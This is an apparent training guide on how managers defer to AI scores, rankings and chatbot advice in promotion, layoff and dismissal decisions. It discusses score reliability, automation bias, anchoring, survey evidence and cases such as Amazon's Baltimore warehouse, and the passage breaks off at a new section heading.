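# Training managers to use AI scores and rankings without handing over promotion and termination decisions

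## How AI scores reach promotion and termination decisions

Many managers now see an assessment from software when they decide whom to promote, dismiss or lay off. It may be a score out of 100, a place in a ranking, a warning flag beside a name or a paragraph of advice from a chatbot. This is part of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to carry out, wholly or partly, tasks that human managers used to do. It was once found mainly in platform work such as ride-hailing and food delivery. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, it is now spreading across traditional sectors, and most of the software assists managers rather than replacing them.

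In most companies, a person still holds the promotion or termination meeting and signs the letter. The difficulty for trainers is that a manager can do both without contributing to the decision.

Here, a *tool* is any software that produces a score, ranking, flag, prediction or recommendation about an employee, whether or not its maker sells it for that purpose. An *output* is any of these results.

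### The tools

Productivity trackers, the oldest and simplest of these tools, record work as it happens (parcels scanned, calls handled, minutes idle) and compare the count with a quota. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists seven things that employers monitor with software, including work speed, location, fatigue and the tone of calls and emails. It also lists four ways they use software to evaluate people: setting targets, rewarding good work, sanctioning poor work and keeping a performance leaderboard. Much of this involves no AI. A program needs only arithmetic to count parcels and send a warning when the count falls below a fixed number, but the supervisor who receives that warning faces the same choice as one who receives a machine-learning prediction.

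A performance score combines sources such as past ratings, goals met and colleagues' feedback into one figure for how well someone has done. A promotion-readiness score uses similar material to predict how the person would do in a bigger job, which is harder to know. Vendors increasingly build these features into the personnel systems that managers already use. *HiBob launches Galileo-powered workforce intelligence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes one example from September 2026, a product that combines a company's own workforce data with outside guidance on personnel practice. Its first AI agents cover pay, performance management and job design.

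A layoff ranking orders a group of employees so that the employer can set a cutoff. It often uses another tool's output. In a July 2026 ResumeTemplates.com survey of US managers, reported by the trade publication HR Dive, 80% of those who used AI to help decide layoffs had it weigh performance and productivity scores, 57% attendance, and 42% salary or cost. Some had it weigh factors that employment lawyers would immediately reject: 31% included frequent sick days or medical leave, and 14% included age.

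The most common AI tool in promotion and termination decisions may be ChatGPT, which wasn't designed for them. In June 2025, the careers website Resume Builder surveyed 1,342 US managers about their use of AI. Of those who used it at work, 53% said they relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot, 16% on Google's Gemini and 3% on another tool.

### From raw data to the meeting

A lot happens before the manager sees anything. In a hypothetical case, Dana handles claims at an insurer that has to cut ten of the fifty people in her department. The claims system logs every file she opens and closes. A tool uses these logs and the personnel records to calculate three measures, and ranks her against her colleagues on each. She is at the 30th percentile for claims closed, the 80th for accuracy on audited files and the 20th for attendance. Her attendance is low because she spent six weeks at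 home after an operation.

Someone at the vendor or in the personnel department has chosen the weights: 0.5 for volume, 0.2 for accuracy and 0.3 for attendance. Dana's score is therefore

0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 37.

If the same person had set the weights at 0.3 for volume, 0.5 for accuracy and 0.2 for attendance, Dana would have scored 53 for the same work. The tool sorts the fifty scores, ranks Dana 43rd and colours the last ten rows red. An analyst exports the list to a spreadsheet and deletes the columns that make it hard to read.

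In the meeting, the manager sees a name, a score, a rank and a red cell. The company has the audited files, the calculation and the choice of weights on record somewhere, but they aren't on the screen, and the manager has half an hour to cover ten employees.

A chatbot's output reaches the decision in fewer steps, and the manager supplies the raw data. Suppose Dana's manager pastes in some notes from the year and asks who should be terminated. No one has set how much each factor counts, and rewording the question might change the answer. The manager also chose the notes, so the reply may restate the manager's impressions in more confident prose.

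### Three uses of an output, and what substitution means

The insurer could use Dana's rank in three ways. It could connect the list to the payroll system, so that a red cell triggers a dismissal letter without anyone reviewing it. It could have the manager start from the red cells and follow them unless there is an obvious reason not to, which makes the rank the main basis for the decision. Or the manager could read the audited files, ask the team leaders and check the leave record, using the rank as one input among several.

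In practice these overlap. A manager may sincerely list five considerations even though the rank influenced how they judged all five. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the general tendency to follow an automated output over other evidence, or to miss what the output does not flag.

*Substitution* means letting the output settle the decision, whether or not a person formally signs it. Managers can recognise it by asking whether anything other than the output could have changed the result. If the manager looked at Dana's accuracy record and was willing to keep her on because of it, the decision was the manager's, even if her rank weighed heavily. But if the manager opened only the spreadsheet, Dana's rank settled the decision, even though the manager signed it.

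Substitution can also favour the employee. A manager who promotes someone only because of a high readiness score has handed over the decision just as completely. This attracts less attention because the promoted employee has no reason to complain, and the colleague who lost the promotion may never learn about the score.

*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) traces two academic terms for human sign-off that adds little to an automated decision back to 2019. Ben Wagner used "quasi-automation" to describe a person rubber-stamping the results of an otherwise automatic system. Madeleine Clare Elish called the human in such an arrangement a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact, because the nearest person takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. California and Colorado now have different legal tests for how much a person must contribute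 to a decision.

### Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore

In a well-known dispute over who made a dismissal decision, an Amazon warehouse worker complained about losing his job to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles unfair labour practice charges. A lawyer for Amazon answered in a 2018 letter, which Lecher (2019) made public in the Verge article *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*. The lawyer wrote that Amazon's system tracks each worker's productivity rate and "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" "without input from supervisors". She also wrote that the company had dismissed "hundreds" of people at the site for missing productivity quotas between August 2017 and September 2018.

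Technical.ly's *Amazon fired 300 Baltimore fulfillment center employees in a year over productivity* identified the site as BWI2, on Broening Highway. An Amazon spokesperson said the number of firings was approximately 300. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff, so Amazon was dismissing more than a tenth of them a year for productivity alone, according to a calculation from Lecher's article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*.

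The tracker's measurements included "time off task", the minutes in which a worker scanned nothing. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* explains the sequence the lawyer described. Low output or an unexplained absence triggered a warning. Managers asked workers daily about absences such as bathroom breaks, and could stop the warning if they accepted the explanation. After several warnings, the system fired the worker.

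Amazon rejected this account. It told Lecher that supervisors could override the process, and it told KUOW that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminated anyone. The company said its outside lawyer had made an error and that it was correcting the record with the labour board. It also pointed to safeguards: the slowest 5% of workers went on a training plan, dismissed workers could appeal, and the company changed its target rates only when more than 75% of a site's workers were meeting them.

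The two accounts conflict on whether the last step was automatic. Both allow that a supervisor could step in, but that settles less than Amazon's reply implies, because a supervisor who never used the power to override would have dismissed exactly the people the software picked. How often supervisors stopped a warning, and on what grounds, matters more. SmarterArticles makes the same point, and adds that in June 2021 Amazon began averaging time off task over a longer period. That change made the measure fluctuate less but did not alter the supervisor's role.

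### How common the practice is

Estimates vary enormously with whom the pollster asked. Three recent surveys ask about promotions or job losses directly, and their percentages have different bases.

| Survey | Base of the percentages | Promotions | Layoffs | Firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resume Builder, June 2025 | Managers who use AI to manage people, about 820 of 1,342 | 77% | 66% | 64% |
| ResumeTemplates.com, July 2026, in HR Dive | 1,000 managers, all of them AI users | not reported | 59% | 58% |
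| HiBob, November 2026, in The Global Recruiter | Human resources (HR) professionals, not line managers | 51% | 42% | not reported |

The Resume Builder figures are the most likely to mislead. Of the 1,342 managers surveyed, 65% used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about their direct reports. The 77% and 64% in the table are shares of this smaller group, which is about 61% of the sample. Among all the managers surveyed, about 47% used AI in promotions and 39% in terminations. These shares are still large, but the question was whether managers use AI to "determine" such things, which could mean anything from editing a memo to asking a chatbot whom to fire.

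Both manager surveys also asked how often AI makes decisions without human input. In Resume Builder's survey, 5% of the managers who use AI to manage people let it do so all the time, 16% often and 24% sometimes. In the ResumeTemplates.com survey, 43% of managers had let AI make a layoff decision unsupervised at least occasionally, including 17% who did so often or all the time. Yet 91% said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with, and nearly all of Resume Builder's respondents said something similar. These answers are compatible, but worrying, because a manager must form a view of the employee before disagreeing with a recommendation, and a manager who lets the software run unsupervised has not formed one.

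*Workers Passed Over for Promotion Reconsidered After AI Use* (The Global Recruiter, 2026) reports a HiBob survey that points to a different use of AI, as a check on managers. Among HR professionals who use AI to review decisions about people, 57% said it had prompted them to reconsider someone the company had first passed over for promotion, and 73% had used information from AI to challenge a manager's proposal. This use may well help some people whom a manager had overlooked. But HiBob makes the product that Lagonsin describes, so it has an obvious interest in the finding.

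The sponsors of all three surveys benefit from publicity. Resume Builder and ResumeTemplates.com both used Pollfish, an online polling platform, and people willing to fill in online questionnaires may not resemble managers in general. Both surveys required a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree. The 2026 survey also took only managers at companies with more than 500 employees who already used AI in decisions about their staff, so the drop from 66% to 59% for layoffs is not evidence of a trend. Reported use and trust also vary between surveys. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review* cites a 2026 survey by Headway in which 33% of 1,000 managers had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review, compared with 41% in a similar survey a year earlier. In Resume Builder's survey, 71% of people managers who used AI trusted it to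 make fair decisions about employees, but HR Dive cites a survey by the software company Avature in which 98% of HR and talent professionals did not trust generative AI to make workforce decisions at all.

The OECD surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, using samples designed to be representative. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include shift-scheduling software. Tools for sanctioning poor performance were much rarer, at 14% across the six countries. The survey asked what firms provide, so the 14% probably doesn't include managers who use a chatbot on their own initiative.

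European estimates vary just as widely. Desmarais (2025) reports a study for the European Commission in which a quarter of workplaces used algorithms or AI to automate decisions that managers traditionally made. EPRS compares two 2024 surveys. In one, algorithmic management affected 42.3% of EU workers, and in the other, 14.5% of firms used it. Part of the gap arises because one survey counts workers and the other counts firms, and a few large employers can account for many workers.

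Both manager surveys found gaps in training. Among Resume Builder's managers who use AI to manage people, 32% had received formal training in doing so ethically, 43% had received informal guidance and 24% had received neither. A year later, 38% of the ResumeTemplates.com respondents, all of whom used AI for personnel decisions, had never had training in its ethical use for that purpose. Both surveys asked about ethics in general terms, so a manager could truthfully report formal training without ever having practised questioning a score like Dana's.

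## What a score can and cannot tell a manager

To question a score like Dana's, a manager needs to know roughly how the software calculates it. Dana's was simple because someone set the weights by hand. Many tools instead work out the weights from the company's own records, which adds another source of error.

### From a target to a number

Suppose the insurer also buys a promotion-readiness score for its claims handlers. Someone first chooses a target, in this case how well a claims handler would do as a team leader. Nobody can measure that before the promotion, so the vendor uses a stand-in (a proxy) that is already on file, the rating each past team leader got from their own manager after a year in the job. The software then searches five years of records for the combination of earlier measurements, such as claims closed, audit results and appraisal scores, that most closely reproduces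 those ratings. It applies that combination to current staff and gives each person a score or rank.

A tool can target the wrong outcome for the decision. For example, one built to identify team leaders who keep their staff will mislead a director who wants leaders who clear the backlog. Employers can also use a score for a purpose its makers never intended. *Preventing escalation in customer service* describes a call-centre training program in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored trainees' performance. The program's developers had not checked those scores against expert ratings, and they warned that using them for appraisal could produce unfair results.

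The proxy leaves out some of what an employee contributes. If Dana spends an hour a day helping new colleagues with difficult files, the claims system credits each closed file to the colleague and records nothing for her, so her mentoring lowers her score and raises theirs. Her six weeks of leave may also count against her twice, by reducing both her attendance and her volume, since someone who works 46 weeks out of 52 closes about 12% fewer claims at the same speed. The tool avoids this only if someone has set it to divide by weeks worked. The familiar practice of promoting people on their sales results also relies on a proxy.

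A tool fitted to past data carries over any flaws in those data. In *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000) analysed ratings of two groups of more than 2,000 managers each. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager, and the managers also rated themselves. The raters' habits, such as general harshness or generosity, accounted for 62% of the variation in ratings in one group and 53% in the other. The managers' actual performance accounted for only 21% and 25%.

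Those percentages are less certain than they look. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues point out in *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings* that the statistical method behind them can mislead, and that other studies' estimates for general performance range from 3.5% to 24%. Some of the disagreement between raters may also reflect real differences in performance, because a boss and a colleague see different parts of the job. Still, a 2010 study using a different method put the rater's share at about 58%. A tool trained to reproduce ratings will therefore also reproduce some of the differences in how raters score, and may favour people whose former boss rated generously.

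The insurer also can't tell from its records how the people it passed over would have done if promoted, because the records only show how the people it did promote turned out.

### How large a gap has to be

Even a score with a sensible target partly reflects chance. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers often estimate it by measuring the same people twice or comparing two raters' scores.

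Take two hypothetical employees with scores of 74 and 70. Across the company the scores have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 10, and a reliability of 0.80. The probability that the higher-ranked person is truly better is

Φ(d√r / (s√(2(1−r)))),

where d is the gap, s the standard deviation and r the reliability. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Here the top line is 4 × 0.894 = 3.58 and the bottom line is 10 × 0.632 = 6.32. Their ratio is 0.57, and Φ(0.57) is about 71%.

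The formula accounts for luck, since high scores tend to include some good luck and low scores some bad luck. The best estimate of the true gap is therefore r × d, or 3.2 points, which is smaller than the visible gap. The standard deviation around that estimate is s√(2r(1−r)), or 5.7 points. Dividing the estimate by its standard deviation gives the same 0.57.

This holds if true scores and errors both follow bell curves, errors are typically as large for one person as for another and unrelated to each other, and the manager knows nothing else about the two people. "Truly better" means better at whatever the score measures. A badge reader records arrival times with almost perfect reliability, but arrival times may have nothing to do with who should lead a team.

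| Gap between two people | Chance the higher scorer is truly better, reliability 0.80 | Same, reliability 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 56% | 54% |
| 4 points | 71% | 65% |
| 10 points | 92% | 83% |

The last column is the more realistic one for a score that draws on managers' ratings. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and estimated the reliability of such ratings at 0.65. Reliability was 0.68 for non-managerial jobs and only 0.57 for managerial ones, so ratings are least dependable for the people a company is considering for senior posts.

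### Rankings and cut-offs

A manager who sees only ranks cannot tell whether a gap is 1 point or 10. Dana scored 37 and ranks 43rd of 50, and the insurer's spreadsheet marks everyone from 41st down in red. The colleague in 40th place might have scored 38 or 45, and the spreadsheet would look the same.

Ranks are also evenly spaced when the scores behind them are bunched together. In a group of fifty whose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, people ranked next to each other near the cutoff for the bottom fifth are only about 0.7 points apart. At a reliability of 0.80, the typical error in one person's score is about 4.5 points, so bad luck of an ordinary size can lower someone's rank by about six places.

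Most of the time this does little harm, because it matters little whether someone ranks 25th or 31st. With a cut-off, however, one of those 0.7-point gaps decides the whole outcome. On the same assumptions, about a quarter of the people below a bottom-fifth cut-off would be above it if the scores contained no error. If an insurer used that cut-off to dismiss ten people, that would be two or three of them.

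In *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the same AI model graded 435 students' exams four times. The average grade barely changed, and 94.7% of students either passed every time or failed every time. The other 23 passed in some runs and failed in others. A manager normally sees only one run, and so can't tell which employees' results would change in another.

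### Why most flags can be wrong

Some tools return a flag instead of a score, and managers can easily read too much into a flag. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 staff underperform, and that a tool flags 80% of them (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of everyone else (its specificity).

The tool flags 40 of the 50 underperformers. It also flags 10% of the other 950, or 95 people. Of the 135 people flagged, 40, or about 30%, are underperformers. A manager told that the tool was "80 to 90% accurate" would probably have guessed a much higher percentage.

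Most flags are wrong because underperformance is rare, so a small error rate among the many good employees produces more flags than a high detection rate among the few poor ones. In a department where 200 of 1,000 people underperformed, the same tool would return 160 correct flags and 80 false ones, so two-thirds would be right. A manager therefore can't use a vendor's accuracy figures to judge how far to trust a flag without a rough estimate of how common underperformance is locally.

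The flag in the first example raises the chance that someone is underperforming from 5% to 30%, which is a good reason to look at the person's work but not to dismiss them. The figures are also less reliable than they appear. Nobody has a list of who "truly" underperforms, so the vendor probably calculated sensitivity and specificity against past ratings, which have all the problems that Scullen and Jackson describe.

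### When a language model does the rating

When a manager describes an employee to a chatbot and asks for a rating, the chatbot answers from its general training and has not been fitted to the company's records. Researchers have tested this kind of rating mostly on essays, exams and job applications, which are easier to get than personnel files, though a few have looked at work performance.

The most encouraging result comes from a task where performance could be measured objectively. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) describes an experiment in which online workers typed out text from hard-to-read images. Human supervisors saw a worker's result on one page out of ten, plus the average and spread for all workers, and estimated the worker's overall accuracy. They rated workers almost 10 points higher, on a scale of 100, when the rating determined a bonus. OpenAI's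 GPT-5-mini got the same information, and the bonus made no difference to its ratings. Its error was about 9 points smaller than the humans' without a bonus and 13 points smaller with one. It also adjusted for luck almost exactly as a statistician would. For example, when a worker got 30% on the sampled page, it estimated an overall accuracy of about 36%, closer to the average of 42.5%.

Without such numbers, the same model rated leniently. The researchers gave it the names of the chief executives of S&P 500 companies and told it to sort them into fifths by their performance in 2024. It put 0.2% of them in the bottom fifth, where 20% belonged by definition. Having it rate five at a time raised the figure only to 0.8%. A manager who pastes in a few notes about Dana is closer to this situation than to the typing task. If nearly everyone gets a 3 or a 4, employees who lose their jobs will have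 nearly the same scores as those who keep them.

*From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026) compared several models with human raters on 744 pieces of written work, using the consensus of outside experts as the standard. The best models' ratings correlated with the experts' at up to 0.62, against 0.50 for the pooled human ratings. That is a real advantage, but even a correlation of 0.62 leaves about 60% of the variation in the experts' ratings unexplained. The older GPT-4 was also prone to the halo effect, in which one good or bad impression colours every other judgement.

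**Repeated runs.** An AI model can give different ratings when the same request is repeated. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), models judged chatbot answers three times each. On one widely used test, even the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. Results are steadier on other tasks, but scores can still change slightly and often when reliability is high. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), three models scored 996 short answers from 0 to 4, and all had reliabilities above 0.93 across runs. Yet the GPT model gave exactly the same score only 36% of the time. Its scores moved by about a quarter of a point on average, which matters mainly to people near a cut-off.

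A model can also be consistent and wrong. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a 1,000-point scale. The models agreed with the human grades about equally well on which essays were better, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest model's average score was 219 points below the most generous one's. With a pass mark of 600, one harsh model failed 56% of all the essays even though human graders had passed them. Adjusting its scores against 100 human-graded essays cut this to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that the graders had failed.

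Harshness also changed between versions of the same model. Scores fell by 133 points when Sunkavalli moved from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. An employer that made a similar switch between two annual reviews could mistake harsher scoring for a decline in employees' performance.

Rerunning one prompt on one model reveals only part of the variation in AI scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated data, in which a consistency of 0.93 across reruns fell to 0.74 once the calculation counted differences between prompts and models as error.

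The best evidence on written appraisals comes from an older study, *Taking It Easy* (Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer, 2024), which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to score the comments in six sets of reviews, four by managers about their staff and two by working students about their supervisors. On comments from managers recruited online, GPT-4's scores correlated at 0.88 with human readers' scores of the same comments. On a European wholesaler's annual reviews, using GPT-3.5 and a reworded prompt, the correlation was only 0.58. The paper's detailed results allow a rough breakdown of that drop. Moving to the wholesaler's reviews lowered the correlation from 0.88 to 0.70, switching to the weaker model lowered it to 0.60, and rewording the prompt lowered it to 0.58. These models are long out of date, but the breakdown is still instructive because the largest loss came from applying a tested method to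 another organisation's reviews.

The wording of a prompt can sometimes greatly change how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models reviewing research papers missed most of the errors that researchers had planted. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify the content roughly doubled the number of errors they found. A manager who asks a chatbot to "summarise" a file may get a much less careful check than one who asks it to look for mistakes.

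**Group differences.** Researchers often test for bias by changing only a name, pronoun or gender label and comparing the results. The direction of the bias varies. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a study in which models rated women and people of colour above White men with identical qualifications. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews earlier work, including a test of 22 models across 70 professions in which nearly all the models preferred female candidates. But in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models scored women 0.82 points lower on a ten-point scale when the job posting used assertive rather than cooperative language, while men's scores did not change.

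Almost all of this concerns hiring. Rozado (2026) tested how models choose between two people when the gender labels are swapped, and the Manhattan Institute, which published the report, lists promotions and layoffs among the decisions it covered. The report concluded that demographic information can influence the models' choices. A manager can't safely assume that a model is neutral, or guess which group it favours. The employer has to test its own tool with its own prompts, separately from any statistical test for group disparity in its final decisions. Swapping names would also miss a problem like Dana's, because her medical leave lowers her score whatever name is on the file.

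### Questions to ask about any score

Before relying on a score, a manager should be able to answer these questions or know who can.

- What did the tool's makers want to measure, and what did they measure instead? "Performance" is not an answer, but "claims closed per week worked" is.
- Does that match this decision? A score for the current job may predict little about a bigger one.
- Whose past ratings or decisions did the tool learn from?
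- What has this person done that leaves no trace in the data, and did leave, part-time hours or a change of role affect the inputs?
- How reliable is the score, and is the gap between these two people larger than its usual error?
- How far is this person from the cut-off in points, rather than in places?
- If it is a flag, how many of the last hundred people it flagged here turned out to have the problem?
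- If a language model produced it, does the rating survive a second run, a reworded request and a different name? *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends checking both reruns and rewordings, and warns that setting a model's randomness to zero does not make reruns unnecessary.
- Who has compared the scores with the actual work of people in this company, and have the tool, the model or the review form changed since?

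## Why managers defer to a score

A manager can know every question on that list and still defer to the score. Some managers trust it too much. Others doubt it but don't have time to check it, or would rather not explain a different choice. Trainers need to distinguish these causes because a remedy for one may not help with another.

In two large experiments published in 2025, researchers gave people biased advice and recorded what they did with it. One experiment covered hiring, and the other hiring and lending. Neither tested promotion or dismissal, so applying the results to a case like Dana's takes some inference.

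### Choosing candidates with a biased AI

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two of the candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, with names and club memberships that signalled their race. Other raters had judged the work histories of these four about equally good. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant chose him. Every remaining shortlist therefore had two people from one racial group and one from the other.

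Participants did the first round without help. In the next three, they also saw recommendations that the researchers had chosen but presented as an AI's. One set favoured neither group. Another had a moderate bias, which either matched the bias found in tests of three real language models or reversed it. The last set recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The results for the high-status jobs were as follows.

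| Recommendations shown | Share favouring White candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

People matched the AI almost exactly when its bias was moderate and resisted only slightly when it was severe. For low-status jobs, the figures in the two severe conditions were 85% and 14%. Previous hiring experience made no detectable difference.

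The design probably overstates how far people would follow a bad recommendation when the right answer is visible. The candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by using the AI to break a tie. The participants were also online volunteers on a fixed payment, and nobody's job depended on their choices. But near-ties are common where relying on a score does the most damage. The insurer's cut-off separates people who may be less than a point apart, and a manager who sees little difference between them is in much the same position as these participants.

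Wilson and colleagues also had participants take an implicit association test, which times how fast someone sorts words and pictures to measure how closely they associate, for instance, White people with high status. Some took it before choosing candidates and others afterwards. Those who took it first shifted about 13% towards less stereotypical choices, such as favouring Black candidates for high-status jobs more often.

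University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies might reduce bias by including such tests in hiring training. The evidence for this is thin. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that varied with job status, but none of the individual before-and-after comparisons was significant. The reported effect also didn't depend on which recommendations people saw, so the test may have made them stereotype less without making them less reliant on the AI. Their scores on the test didn't predict their choices either.

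### Professionals who rejected advice, but not the biased advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first measured the effort and trustworthiness of about 500 people in a laboratory and used the data to train two recommendation systems. The "generic" system aimed only at accuracy, and it favoured men and Germans. The "fair" system also protected gender and nationality. Some professionals saw recommendations and some did not.

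In a conference abstract, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the generic, discriminatory system as often as the fair one, 55% of the time. The generic system pushed the professionals' choices against women and Italians. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, although their own prejudices still had an effect.

A rate of 55% doesn't look like blind obedience, since these people rejected nearly half the advice they got. In interviews, they said they were better than AI at judging individual cases. But they did not separate the bad advice from the good. Suppose 20 of 100 recommendations are discriminatory, and reviewers reject 45% of all recommendations, whether discriminatory or not. They will stop 9 of the discriminatory ones and let 11 through, while rejecting 36 of the 80 sound ones. An employer that looked only at the total would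 see 45 overrides and might conclude that its reviewers were careful.

One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recommendation to hire one man ahead of one woman looks the same whether the system is fair or biased, and the difference shows only over many decisions. Dana's manager can't see that pattern with ten names and half an hour.

### Acting on a wrong output, and missing what it leaves out

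Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey set out the standard account of automation bias in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Much of the research behind it concerns pilots and others who monitor machines. The review distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system did not flag it. It attributes both largely to reduced attention. Experts and beginners alike look less for problems when they have a machine to do it.

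Managers tend to think of the first kind of error, such as dismissing Dana because of a rank that her medical leave lowered. Errors of omission are harder to notice because nothing on the screen prompts a second look. A manager who reviews only flagged staff won't find the underperformers the tool missed. In promotions, the person harmed may be a good candidate whose readiness score was too low for the shortlist.

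In a layoff the two errors reinforce each other. The insurer has to cut ten people, so if the manager reads Dana's files and decides to keep her, someone in one of the forty rows the manager hasn't examined must go instead. Replacing Dana on the list means starting a second investigation, which the manager can avoid by leaving the list alone.

### The pull of the first number

Anchoring is people's tendency to stay close to a number they have already seen, even a useless one. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a rigged wheel of fortune, then asked people to estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. People who had seen the wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates.

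Unlike automation bias, anchoring doesn't require trust in the source. A manager may think the insurer's formula is crude and still feel, after seeing a score of 37, that 50 is generous for Dana. Without seeing the score, the same manager might have given her 60 based on the same files.

Researchers can measure the pull of a number if they know what someone thought beforehand. The usual measure, the weight of advice, is

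(final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement).

If the manager starts at 60, sees a score of 37 and ends at 50, the weight given to the score is (50 − 60) / (37 − 60), or about 0.43. A weight of 0 means the score had no effect, and 1 means the manager adopted it completely. If the manager sees the score before forming a view, there is no first judgement to put into the formula, so neither the manager nor anyone who later reviews the decision can tell how far the score moved the manager's judgement.

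Some of Wilson's results would fit anchoring. Participants who called the AI's recommendations poor still changed their choices. When the AI strongly favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates than they were without AI. However, the experiment used recommendations instead of scores, and Wilson and colleagues say scoring still needs testing. The result does cast doubt on what managers report about themselves. Managers who tell pollsters they would override a recommendation they disagreed with may be sincere, but may not notice that the recommendation has changed their opinion.

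### Too little time to check

A manager who has half an hour to review ten employees can spend three minutes on each, which is not long enough to read one disputed claims file. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation least well when other tasks compete for their attention. Line managers nearly always have other tasks competing for theirs. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were less likely to over-rely on AI when the task was easy. Their own experiment gave every participant four minutes, to imitate the pace of real résumé screening, so it can't show how much better people would have done with twenty.

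Managers also come to check less because checks usually find nothing. Suppose a tool is wrong about one employee in ten, its errors are independent, and a manager checks twenty of its outputs. A manager who catches every error has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of finding none. A hurried manager who catches only half the errors has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). Less thorough checking therefore makes the tool look more accurate, and a manager who finds no errors could reasonably decide that checking is a waste of time.

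### Outputs that fit a stereotype

People may also follow a recommendation that matches what they already believe about a group and question one that doesn't. If Dana's manager half suspects that people who take long medical leave lack commitment, Dana's low attendance score will seem to confirm it, and the manager won't check her leave record. The manager might question the same score for a colleague without that reputation.

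The evidence for this is mixed. In Wilson's experiment, people followed recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as those that fitted them. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, severe bias that fitted the stereotype changed choices by only 4% on average, while severe bias against it changed them by 49.3%. Wilson and colleagues suggest that bias fitting the stereotype was more obvious, so sceptical people noticed and discounted it. They also cite a 2024 experiment with German and Turkish candidates in which people relied less on an AI once they noticed its bias. The finding about sceptical participants needs repeating, because it comes from an exploratory analysis and participants rated the recommendations only after making their choices.

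Gaudeul and colleagues found that overseers were more selective, often accepting an AI's biases when these matched their organisation's norms and aims. The two findings may be compatible. Most Americans know the stereotype that links White men with well-paid jobs, and can be on guard against it. People are much less likely to recognise their own firm's idea of a committed employee as a bias.

### The decision that is easier to defend

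A manager can see that a score is wrong and follow it anyway to avoid blame. If Dana's manager dismisses her because the AI ranked her low, and this turns out to be a mistake, the manager can point out that the company bought the ranking and everyone else used it. If the manager keeps her against the ranking and she does badly, the manager alone is responsible.

A simple model shows how strong this incentive can be. Let p be the manager's estimate of the probability that the score is wrong about Dana, F the blame for wrongly following it and O the blame for wrongly overriding it. Following the score carries an expected blame of p × F, and overriding it (1 − p) × O. A manager who wants only to avoid blame will therefore override when

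p > O / (O + F).

If a mistaken override attracts three times as much blame as a mistaken dismissal, a manager trying to minimize blame will override the score only when more than 75% sure that the employee should stay. A manager who is 70% sure that Dana should stay will therefore sign her dismissal. This manager has no automation bias, and another lesson on the limits of scores would help only if it raised their confidence above 75%. If both mistakes attracted equal blame, the threshold would fall to 50%.

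Interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment suggest that professionals feel this kind of pressure, although the interviews didn't measure it. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that participants often put company interests before fairness, and that they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Where a company has given no such guidance, managers have to explain a decision only when it departs from the output.

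### The shop in San Francisco

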